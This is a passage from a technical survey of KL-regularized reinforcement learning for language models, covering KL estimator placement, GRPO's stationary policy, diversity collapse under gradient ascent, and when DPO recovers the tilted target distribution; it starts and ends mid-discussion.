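A controller that adjusts β to hold the KL near a chosen value, like the one in the first RLHF work on language models, explicitly changes the target. If training kept up with these changes, the policy would settle at the tilted target with the chosen KL. In the example where the reference is right 10% of the time, a chosen value of 1 nat leads to β ≈ 0.33 and an accuracy of about 69%. No tilted target for that question is more than 2.30 nats from the reference, so a chosen value of 3 nats has no solution. The controller would keep lowering β, and the policy could reach 3 nats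 only by making its correct answers less varied.

### Estimating the penalty

Trainers estimate KL(π_θ‖π_ref) from samples. Let u = π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) for an answer y drawn from the trained policy. The two common estimators are

K1 = −log u and K3 = u − 1 − log u.

K1 and K3 both have the right average, because u averages to 1 under the trained policy. K1 can be negative for a single sample. K3 became popular because it is never negative and usually varies less.

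The gradient of an average over the policy's own samples has two parts, because changing θ changes both the KL estimate for each answer and the probability of each answer. When the estimate is in the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number that multiplies ∇log π_θ(y), so the gradient includes only the change in probabilities. When the estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation ignores how θ affects the sampling, so the gradient includes only the change in the estimate. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out the consequences for the loss, and Shah and colleagues compare both placements.

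For K1 the first effect averages to zero, as in the derivation of ∇J. K1 in the reward is therefore exactly right, and K1 in the loss supplies noise and no penalty. K3 in the loss gives

E[∇K3] = −Σ π_ref(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ),

which is the gradient of the forward KL. K3 in the reward gives the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL.

| Placement | Divergence that the expected update penalizes | Training runs by Shah and colleagues |
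|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | stable |
| K1 in the loss | none | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π_θ) | collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π_θ) | stable |

The middle column applies when the policy makes a single choice among complete outputs. For text, most software applies the estimators token by token, and a penalty in the loss then does not account for how each token affects later ones. K3 in the loss becomes a sum of forward KLs over next tokens, computed on prefixes sampled from the trained policy. Tang and Munos note that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole texts.

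They also show that the strength of K3's penalty is arbitrary. Multiplying its u − 1 term by any number λ leaves the KL estimate unbiased, because that term averages to zero. But differentiating the result gives λ·∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ), so λ, which is meant only to control noise, also determines the strength of the penalty. A third estimator, K2 = (log u)²/2, is biased, but using it in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single choice. Using K1 or K3 in both the reward and the loss is also correct when the samples are fresh, because the two contributions add up to the full derivative.

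### What the estimators do in training

Tang and Munos tested the theory on a problem with 100 possible outputs, where they could compute π* exactly. They started from the reference policy and repeated each experiment 100 times. With the correct gradient, the policy approached π* and then levelled off at a distance that shrank with more samples per step. This remaining distance is an optimization gap caused by noise. With K1 or K3 in the loss, the policy got no closer to π*. More samples did not help with K3, where the policy converged to the optimum for a forward-KL penalty.

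Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics with β = 0.001. Putting the K3 estimator of KL in the loss and using the correct token-level gradient led to similar rewards at the same KL from the reference. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that forward and reverse KL were nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. This model started much further from its target, and K3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL. The correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and gradients that also counted the effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

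For the broader comparison, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with five sampled answers per problem and β between 0.05 and 1. To isolate the effect of the penalty, they used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same problem from each answer's reward and doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

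K1 in the loss should behave like training without a penalty, and in the stable runs it did. In other runs, including the Llama runs at every β except 0.1, the added noise destabilized training. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Shah and colleagues attribute this collapse to high bias and variance, but the table suggests more specifically that the forward KL enters with the wrong sign. Training then rewards the policy for lowering the probability of outputs that the reference produces. That reward has no upper limit, because KL(π_ref‖π_θ) goes to infinity as the policy's probability of such an output goes to zero.

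K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. At β = 0.1, putting K1 or K3 in both the reward and the loss also beat K3 in the loss alone. These results support the theory about gradients, but Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, not distance to π*, and a higher β generally lowered accuracy. In their experiment on predicting the behaviour of code, the run with no penalty did best.

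They also tested asynchronous training, in which answers come from a policy several updates old. None of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient in this setting. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both still kept training stable in cases where it failed without a penalty, so a penalty can be useful even when its gradient is biased.

Training libraries differ in how they handle the KL penalty. Tang and Munos say these errors may affect two open-source libraries, TRL and Open Instruct. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and report that another library, Prime-RL, seems to have dropped its KL loss term. Readers therefore can't determine which optimum a model was trained towards if the paper gives only β and "KL penalty".

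### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

K3 in the loss, for a single choice, amounts to maximizing E[r(y)] − β·KL(π_ref‖π). Only two parts of this depend on π:

Σ π(y)·r(y) + β·Σ π_ref(y)·log π(y).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another must gain nothing. The derivative r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) must therefore have the same value Λ for every output, which gives

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)).

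Multiplying the condition by π(y) and summing gives Λ = E[r(y)] + β. For a binary reward, write p for the policy's accuracy and p₀ for the reference's. Adding up the correct answers gives

p·(p + β − 1) = β·p₀.

In the 10% example with β = 0.228, this gives the accuracy of about 80% mentioned earlier, and Λ ≈ 1.03. The policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 36, compared with 81 for the tilted target.

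The tilted target's error rate falls exponentially as β shrinks, while the forward-KL optimum's falls only in proportion to β. At β = 0.001, the forward-KL policy in the example is wrong about 0.09% of the time. Hardly any benchmark could distinguish it from a perfect policy, but it is still about 0.9 nats from the tilted target, and its gap in log-ratio between right and wrong answers is 9.2, compared with 1,000 for the target.

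This may explain part of the advantage Shah and colleagues found for putting K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05 in the example, the tilted target is almost always right, while the forward-KL optimum is right 96% of the time. But it can't explain all of the advantage, because K1 in the reward also did better at β = 1, where it should do worse according to the example.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of the objective with a forward-KL penalty is not the gradient of KL(h‖π_θ) for any fixed distribution h, so training on it is not equivalent to imitating a fixed distribution. The common intuition that forward KL makes a model cover every alternative therefore does not directly apply.

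### GRPO's stationary policy

GRPO does without a value function. It samples a group of G answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In its original form it puts K3 in the loss. Vojnovic and Yun ask which policies are stationary, meaning that a policy which generated the samples would also be the best response to them. They find that every answer with positive probability must satisfy

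π(y)·[ 1 − (A(y) − Ā)/β ] = π_ref(y),

where A(y) is the expected normalized advantage of answer y and Ā is its average over the policy. The factor that multiplies the reference probability is 1/(1 − x), with x = (A(y) − Ā)/β, where the tilted target has an exponential.

With groups of two and a binary reward, the division by the standard deviation has no net effect. A correct answer gets an advantage of 1 when its partner is wrong and 0 otherwise, which averages 1 − p, and a wrong answer averages −p. These are the ordinary advantages, so the stationary policy is exactly the forward-KL optimum. In large groups the standard deviation approaches σ = √(p(1 − p)), and the effective penalty weight becomes β·σ. The penalty weakens as the policy becomes more consistent. Applying the formulas of Vojnovic and Yun to the 10% example gives these accuracies:

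| β | Tilted target | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% | 59% |
| 0.228 | 90% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% | 99.2% |
| 0.04 | over 99.9999% | 96.4% | 99.87% |

The last row uses the default β that Vojnovic and Yun report for TRL. GRPO can end up either more accurate or less accurate than the tilted target, depending on β and the group size, so no simple rescaling of β makes the two agree on all questions. In every column, correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference. Any loss of variety among correct answers would therefore have to come from the way training approaches GRPO's stationary policy, not from the policy itself.

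Vojnovic and Yun also describe two changes that together return the optimum to the tilted form. Multiplying the K3 term by the ratio of new to old probability turns the penalty into the intended reverse KL, and not dividing by the standard deviation restores the ordinary reward.

When groups are large, correcting only the penalty still doesn't make GRPO optimize the KL-regularized objective. Yao and colleagues show that, for a binary reward, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximize 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. The slope of this function grows without limit as p approaches 1, and it outweighs the reverse-KL penalty there. In the 10% example with β = 0.228, the objective rises until p = 1, so the optimum is the filtered distribution even though β is positive. At β = 1, a policy that starts at 10% would stop at about 45%, although 100% is also stable.

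The same division makes it risky to move K1 into GRPO's reward, even though this placement worked best with RLOO. Yao and colleagues tried it on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, and all three collapsed. They blame the nonlinear objective, which no longer separates reward from penalty. The effect is most extreme when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. The rewards then differ only by their KL terms, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so the penalty acts at full strength on those prompts however small the developer set β.

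Their alternative, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the verifier's reward alone, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios for the current token and all later ones. This accounts for the current token's effect on later tokens, which a penalty in the loss leaves out. FRPO keeps the arcsine objective, however, so for small β its target is the filtered distribution. Yao and colleagues compared methods by pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 64% with FRPO and 51% with GRPO with the penalty in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 41% with FRPO and 47% with GRPO.

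## Regularization without a KL penalty

When β is 0, as in many recent recipes for reasoning models, there is no tilted target, and the update rule and starting point determine which fully correct policy the model approaches. Exact natural-gradient steps still move the policy through the tilted distributions. Ordinary gradient ascent leaves that path because it makes the likelier of two equally good answers even more likely relative to the other.

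### What holds the policy back

Without a KL penalty, the policy stays near the reference mainly because it learns only from answers it generates itself, so an answer it almost never generates goes unrewarded. Training runs also end after a limited number of small steps. In GRPO, a group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect has zero advantages and produces no update.

PPO's clipping only weakly restrains drift from the reference, because it compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch. A token that becomes 20% more probable with each batch is more than ten times as probable after 13 batches. *LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) gives π_old·exp(A/η) as the ideal result of one such limited update, where A is the advantage and η sets the step size. The paper writes the limit in terms of KL(π_old‖π), but the exponential form requires KL(π‖π_old). The difference is negligible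 for small steps.

### Early stopping as tilting

Suppose each step solves a small KL-regularized problem whose reference is the current policy π_k:

maximize E[r(y)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_k).

The solution is π_{k+1} ∝ π_k·exp(η·r). This is mirror descent, and for a table of probabilities it coincides with an exact natural-gradient step, which adds η·r(y) to the parameter of each output. The exponents add up, so after K steps from the reference

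π_K ∝ π_ref·exp(ηK·r).

This is the tilted target with β = 1/(ηK). If the reference is right 10% of the time, stopping at ηK ≈ 4.39 gives a policy that is right 90% of the time. With a binary reward, the policy approaches the filtered distribution as training continues indefinitely. This is the fully correct policy closest to the reference.

All questions share one β only if they all receive the same number of steps. Even in the ideal case, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives questions different values of β, because it speeds up training on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With large groups and small natural-gradient steps, a run long enough to raise the success rate on one question from 10% to 90% would raise it on another from 1% to about 73%. The tilted target with β = 0.228, which gives the same rise on the first question, would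 raise the second to only 45%.

Nobody trains large models with exact natural gradients. The method multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each combination of parameter changes alters the output distribution. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this matrix has about 5 × 10^19 entries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies inverting the matrix as the bottleneck, and Sun (2026), in *Randomized Advantage Transformation (RAT)*, proposes a way to avoid it for control tasks.

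Sampling is a further obstacle. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses natural-gradient training with an exact Fisher matrix but a reward gradient estimated from sampled answers. With a tabular policy, a correct answer with a probability of 2% is missing from 85% of batches of eight, and a single occurrence raises its parameter by 6.25η. The steps are right on average, but sampling noise makes the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers drift randomly.

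### Plain gradient ascent favours the likelier answer

For a table, the ordinary gradient of expected reward with respect to θ(y) is π(y)·A(y), where A(y) = r(y) − E[r]. The natural gradient has no factor π(y). That factor gives the equation that Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive for any two outputs:

d/dt log( π(y₁)/π(y₂) ) = π(y₁)·A(y₁) − π(y₂)·A(y₂).

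If the reference gives two correct answers probabilities of 8% and 2%, the average reward is 0.1 and both answers have an advantage of 0.9. The log of the ratio of their probabilities at first grows at a rate of (0.08 − 0.02)·0.9 = 0.054 per unit of time t, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The tilted target would keep the ratio at 4 to 1.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, found a quantity that makes the whole path easy to calculate. For two outputs with equal rewards, exp(−θ(y₂)) − exp(−θ(y₁)) never changes. Setting each θ to the log of its starting probability makes this difference 50 − 12.5 = 37.5. By the time accuracy reaches 90%, the two answers have these probabilities:

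| Update rule | Answer that began at 8% | Answer that began at 2% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 72% | 18% | 4 to 1 |
| Plain gradient, one wrong answer | 86.8% | 3.2% | 27 to 1 |
| Plain gradient, very many wrong answers | 89.7% | 0.3% | about 300 to 1 |

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio keeps rising, but leave open whether the weaker answer eventually vanishes. It does, because the parameters' gradients sum to zero, which keeps the sum of the parameters constant. The wrong answers' parameters fall without limit, so at least one correct answer's parameter must rise without limit. The fixed difference allows this only for the correct answer that was most likely at the start, so that answer ends with all the probability.

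In Sinha and colleagues' analysis, collapse comes from the expected-reward objective together with plain gradient steps on a table. Their conclusion that maximizing expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the optimization algorithm, is too strong. The natural gradient maximizes the same objective and keeps the ratio at 4 to 1. They also write in their abstract that the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward, which is true of the natural gradient but not of the equation they prove.

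Sampling noise adds to the problem. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train a small tabular policy with three correct outputs. Even when all outputs started equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever correct one it happened to sample more often, until that output dominated. Once an answer's probability falls far below one over the group size, the answer rarely appears in a group, so its probability seldom recovers.

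*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that sampling noise can reduce diversity even when accuracy is already perfect. The model in the paper writes paths between nodes of a graph and earns a reward of 1 for a valid path. Once it chooses only valid next nodes, the exact gradient is zero, but each update still makes the sampled path more probable because that path earned a reward. These updates cancel on average. The expected divergence from a uniform choice among valid nodes still grows, because the divergence is a convex function of the parameters, and random changes to the parameters raise the average of a convex function.

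In a test with a one-layer transformer on a graph of 100 nodes, training accuracy reached 100% without a penalty, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model wrote only one path for each pair of endpoints. Accuracy on new pairs also declined later in training. The proof applies to rewards with no baseline subtracted. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would stop this drift on questions that the model always gets right. Any loss of diversity on those questions would have to happen before the model reaches that point or result from training on other questions.

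With a penalty, the planning model kept several paths per pair but had lower training accuracy. At the stable point, the probability of each next node is proportional to its original probability times exp(p/λ), where λ is the penalty weight and p is the chance that the trained model finishes validly from that node. This is similar to the tilted target, but the exact target averages exp(r/λ) over the reference model's continuations, while this policy averages the reward r over its own continuations and then exponentiates.

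### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor π(y) by dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. Treating that probability as a constant when differentiating gives

dθ(y)/dt = r(y) − π(y)·Σ r(y′),

which is zero when π(y) is proportional to r(y). The method therefore has a definite target, but not the tilted one. The answers that began at 8% and 2% would end at 50% each. An outcome with half the reward of another would get half its probability, however likely the reference considered either one.

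The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group, with a floor to prevent extreme weights. Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known, finite list of valid solutions, and measured the share of those solutions that the trained model found. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the share from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional reconstruction and from 9.5% to 61% for Boolean programs. All the runs, including those with GRPO, used a KL penalty toward the pretrained model.

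The estimate works only if different samples can count as the same outcome. If every answer in a group is worded differently and counted separately, all the frequencies are equal, and the correction multiplies all the rewards by the same number. A developer must therefore decide in advance which differences between answers matter.

### "RL's Razor" and the closest solution

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that training on a model's own samples favours solutions close to the original model in KL. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with binary rewards and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, these models kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while models fine-tuned on worked answers lost much of theirs. The forward KL from the original model, measured on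 the new task, predicted this drop in performance fairly well (R² = 0.71). Training only on the model's own correct answers gave results similar to GRPO's, so using the model's own answers mattered more than using negative examples.

These experiments compare reinforcement learning with imitation of answers from other sources, which were other models in the case of mathematics and science. Showing that reinforcement learning moves the model less than imitation does is much weaker than showing that it finds the closest solution. Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theorem for the stronger claim, which states that policy gradient with a binary reward converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref). For a tabular policy, this is the filtered distribution.

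The proof alternates between discarding the wrong answers from the policy's distribution and fitting the policy to what remains. It assumes that each fit is exact or that the fitting errors have a finite sum. A policy-gradient update takes only a small step toward the fit before the distribution changes again, which leaves an error at least as large as the policy's remaining rate of wrong answers. That rate shrinks exponentially under exact natural-gradient steps, so the sum is finite. But Mei and colleagues proved that it shrinks only like 1/t under plain gradient ascent on a tabular policy, which makes the sum infinite. The theorem therefore does not cover plain gradient ascent, which in the example moves all the probability to the answer that began at 8%. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks do not in general satisfy the theorem's geometric assumptions.

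One of their own experiments suggests that GRPO missed the closest solution. They used GRPO to train a small image classifier to name any digit with the right parity, a task with many correct output distributions. They also calculated the correct distribution nearest to the original model and trained another copy on labels drawn from it. That copy forgot less than the GRPO model. If GRPO had already found the nearest distribution, training on the calculated labels should have reduced forgetting very little.

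Even the solution closest to the reference model on the training questions can be far from it on other questions. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer about half the time as "Alice", who solves questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions made the model answer as Alice almost every time. If nothing else changed, the KL divergence on those questions is only about log 2, or 0.69 nats. Accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The setup is artificial, but it shows that a small KL divergence on the trained task does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities.

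Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, represent a model as a mixture of an old and a new behaviour. Minimizing the forward KL on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero, while minimizing the reverse KL preserves the old behaviour. This does not show that reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour by itself, because their reverse-KL target assigns a share of probability to the old behaviour, and a run with β at 0 has no such target. They also analyse TTT-Discover, a reinforcement learning method with a KL anchor, and find that it can lose the old behaviour entirely if the anchor is too weak.

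### Where a transformer trained with Adam falls

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides the running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of the running average of the squared gradient. This enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients, as the natural gradient does for a tabular policy. Without sampling noise, Adam would move the parameters of both correct answers at nearly the same speed and preserve the 4-to-1 ratio of their probabilities. With batches of eight answers, the rarer answer's gradient is mostly noise, and the parameter of the 8% answer at first moves about 1.8 times as fast as that of the 2% answer, compared with four times as fast under plain gradient ascent.

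Adam would still miss the tilted target when rewards have several levels. Without noise, an answer slightly better than average gains as quickly as a much better one, whereas tilting requires gains in proportion to reward.

These calculations are for tables, and a transformer's answers share parameters. A small plain gradient step changes log π(y) by roughly

η·E[ A(y′)·⟨∇log π(y), ∇log π(y′)⟩ ],

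where the average runs over sampled answers y′, and the angle brackets denote the dot product of the two gradients. If two correct answers use nearly the same reasoning, training on one also raises the other, and their ratio may hardly move. If they have little in common, each depends on its own samples, and the commoner answer gains more. Adam's rescaling changes these dot products in ways that no simple formula captures.

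In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from real models. They tracked the log-probabilities of tokens in fixed texts that the original model had written, in 13 settings with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of these log-probabilities changed almost linearly with the number of training steps (R² above 0.7). Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent left the weights' paths just as linear, so Adam does not explain the pattern.

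Under the natural gradient, the log-ratio between two answers should follow a straight line. Tilting also requires the slope of that line to be proportional to the difference in reward, which Wang, Liu and colleagues did not test. They argue that the weights drift in a nearly fixed direction, the average gradient of the answers that were successful at the start. An answer would then gain according to how closely its gradient matches that average, so a typical correct answer would gain more than an unusual one with the same reward, which would not happen under tilting. One could measure the size of this effect by tracking the log-ratios between several correct answers to the same question during a run with β at 0.

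## When direct preference optimization recovers the target

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It trains a model toward the tilted target by supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons between answers. The tilted target is the only minimizer of the DPO loss when four conditions hold. No real language model meets all four exactly, and the size of the resulting error depends on which condition fails.

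### From the target to a loss

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x),

where x is the prompt. DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose between two answers to the same prompt with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A reward gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10, for example, means that people pick the better answer 75% of the time. When the formula for the reward goes into this model, the term β·log Z(x) cancels, because both answers share a prompt. DPO then puts the trained policy π_θ in the place of π* and maximizes the likelihood of the choices people made. For a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, the loss is

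−log σ( β·log( π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β·log( π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) ).

The quantity β·log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's implicit reward for y. DPO needs no separate reward model and never has to compute Z.

The Bradley–Terry model also fixes the scale of the reward, so β alone determines how sharply the target separates two answers. If people prefer one answer 75% of the time and β = 0.1, the target multiplies the reference model's odds of that answer over the other by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which turns a mild preference into a near-certainty.

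### The four conditions

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited data the DPO loss equals, up to a constant,

Σ n(y₁, y₂)·KL( P*(y₁ beats y₂) ‖ P_θ(y₁ beats y₂) ),

where n counts how often each pair occurs in the data, P* is the true preference probability and P_θ is the one that the implicit reward predicts. A term is zero only when the implicit reward gap equals the true one. If every term is zero and chains of comparisons link all the outputs, the policy passes the slope test exactly and is therefore π*.

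Direct preference optimization recovers the target when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, data are unlimited, comparisons link all the outputs, and the policy class contains the target. When the policy is a table of probabilities, the loss is also convex in the parameters, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local optimum.

Cyclic preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. No reward produces these choices, so there is no tilted target to recover. DPO still returns a policy, which depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

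Limited data matter more when β is small. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to normalization. They find that with n comparisons, DPO's shortfall on the KL-regularized objective is of order d/(βn). By the shortfall identity, dividing this by β gives the distance from the target, which is of order d/(β²n). If β is ten times smaller, DPO therefore needs a hundred times as many comparisons to get equally close.

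### When one answer always wins

If y₁ beats y₂ in every comparison, no finite reward gap fits the data perfectly. The loss keeps falling as the log-ratio between the two answers grows, so its minimum is at infinity, where the policy gives y₂ zero probability. This happens at every positive β, so the KL penalty from which DPO was derived does not restrain the policy on this pair.

Preference data are normally one-sided. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that datasets commonly record two answers per prompt. If a pair is labeled only once, the preferred answer has won 100% of its recorded comparisons, even though the true preference may be 75%. The log-ratio stays finite if training stops early or the network cannot fit each pair separately, but its size then depends on the length of the run as well as on β.

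Gheshlaghi Azar et al., in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

( h − 1/(2β) )²,

where h is the winner's log-ratio to the reference minus the loser's. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), recounts a synthetic experiment of theirs in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

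IPO avoids the problem by changing the target. If the first of two answers wins a fraction p of the time, IPO's loss is lowest when the log-ratio gap h between them is (p − ½)/β. With β = 0.1, the gap is 5 for an answer that always wins and 2.5 for one that wins 75% of the time. In the 75% case, the tilted target for the Bradley–Terry reward requires a gap of 10.99. IPO's optimum is also a tilted distribution, but its reward is an answer's chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative.

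### Answers that the data leave out

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, and the data compare only A and B. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that writes C 99% of the time can have the same loss as one that never writes it. C's final probability depends on how the policy is parameterized and where training starts. For example, suppose the policy is a table with one logit per response, training starts from the reference, A beats B in 75% of comparisons, and β = 0.1. Gradient descent raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, which makes A 243 times as probable as C. C's probability falls from 33% to 0.4%, but the target gives C 50% if it is as good as A.

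*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) bounds DPO's shortfall in J when the reference has global coverage, meaning that no policy gives any answer more than C times its reference probability, for some constant C. If DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on answers drawn from the reference, the shortfall is at most of order C·√ε. Without global coverage, there may be no bound. In the paper's counterexample, the reference gives one of three answers zero probability. A policy can fit the rewards of the other two almost perfectly and still give the third a little probability, which makes KL(π_θ‖π_ref) infinite.

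A language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence stays finite in practice. But with 10^5000 possible outputs, C is at least 10^5000 and the bound is uninformative. Gopalan and colleagues add that the counterexample shows only that a bad policy can fit the data nearly perfectly, not that DPO would return it.

Two-stage training first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then maximizes J for that reward, for example with PPO. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the resulting policy is at most 2R/β nats from the reference, regardless of data quality. Song and colleagues use this bound to replace global coverage with a weaker condition on only the policies within that distance, though they concede that its constant can still be exponentially large. If the reward model is wrong about unseen answers, the policy approaches the tilted target for the wrong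 reward.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a reverse-KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from the policy's own unlabelled samples. They tested it on summaries of at most 53 tokens. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO ended 69 nats from the reference and HyPO 49. GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the comparison summaries 50.5% of the time, and DPO's 44.4% of the time. HyPO restrains drift that the data do not control, but it does not target π*. When all four conditions hold, π* already minimizes the DPO loss, so the extra penalty pulls the policy away from π* and back toward the reference.

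### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The loss falls as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, which can happen even as both become less probable. Gopalan and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues, among others, showing that a single gradient step can lower the preferred answer's probability, an effect called likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to answers outside the comparison.

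Reaching the exact target can require DPO to lower the probability of the preferred answer. Song and colleagues describe a policy over three answers with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where the log-probabilities are linear in the features up to normalization. Let the rewards be 0, 1 and 2, let β = 1, and start from equal probabilities. The data compare only the first two answers, and the second usually wins. DPO fits a log-probability gap of 1 between them, and the features force the same gap between the second and the third. The policy ends at 9%, 24% and 67%, which is exactly the tilted target. The preferred answer falls from 33% to 24% because the third answer, which the data never compare, has a higher reward.

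If the third answer's reward were −5, the data would be the same, so training would produce the same policy, but that policy would now write a terrible answer two thirds of the time. We therefore can't tell from a fall in the preferred answer's probability whether DPO has missed the target without also knowing which answers became more likely.

### When the policy class lacks the target

The example of Gopalan and colleagues removes every difficulty except the last. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, data are unlimited, the optimizer is exact, and the reference gives each of three answers a probability of one third. The rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to

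(e^θ, e^−θ, 1).

Raising the probability of the second answer, which is the best, means lowering the probability of the first. No value of θ gives the tilted target, so there is a representation gap.

The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. Comparisons of the first and third answers have a true reward gap of 1, which requires βθ = 1 and hence θ = 1/β. If nearly all the data are of this kind, DPO therefore moves θ up and the best answer becomes less likely. Comparisons of the first and second have a gap of −1 and require θ = −1/(2β). Comparisons of the second and third require θ = −2/β. DPO settles on a compromise whose weights are the counts in the data. With β = 1, the possibilities work out as follows:

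| Policy | θ | Probabilities of the three answers | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only first against third | 1 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| DPO, only first against second | −0.5 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, only second against third | −2 | 2%, 87%, 12% | 2.75 | 2.09 |
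| Best available θ | −1.0 | 9%, 66%, 25% | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| Tilted target | none | 24%, 67%, 9% | 2.58 | 2.31 |

In the second row, DPO makes the model worse than it was before training, in both expected reward and J. Maximizing J directly could not do that, because θ = 0 is always available. Since β = 1, differences in J are distances in nats. The best available policy is about 0.15 nats from the target, and this distance is the representation gap. DPO trained on the first and third answers is 0.73 nats away. The additional 0.58 nats come from objective mismatch, because DPO and J measure closeness to an unreachable target differently.

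Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage, which the example satisfies with C = 3, is not enough for DPO to find the optimum. This is consistent with the theorem of Song and colleagues, because the theorem assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference's answers, and no value of θ makes it accurate in this example.

A transformer is far more flexible than a one-parameter policy, so the example shows what can happen but not how often. Still, it shows that more or cleaner comparisons don't always bring DPO closer to the target.

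### Comparison with two-stage training

Two-stage training escapes the problem in this example only if its reward model can represent the rewards 2, 3 and 1. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method gets a higher J when data are unlimited and optimization is exact:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
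|---|---|---|
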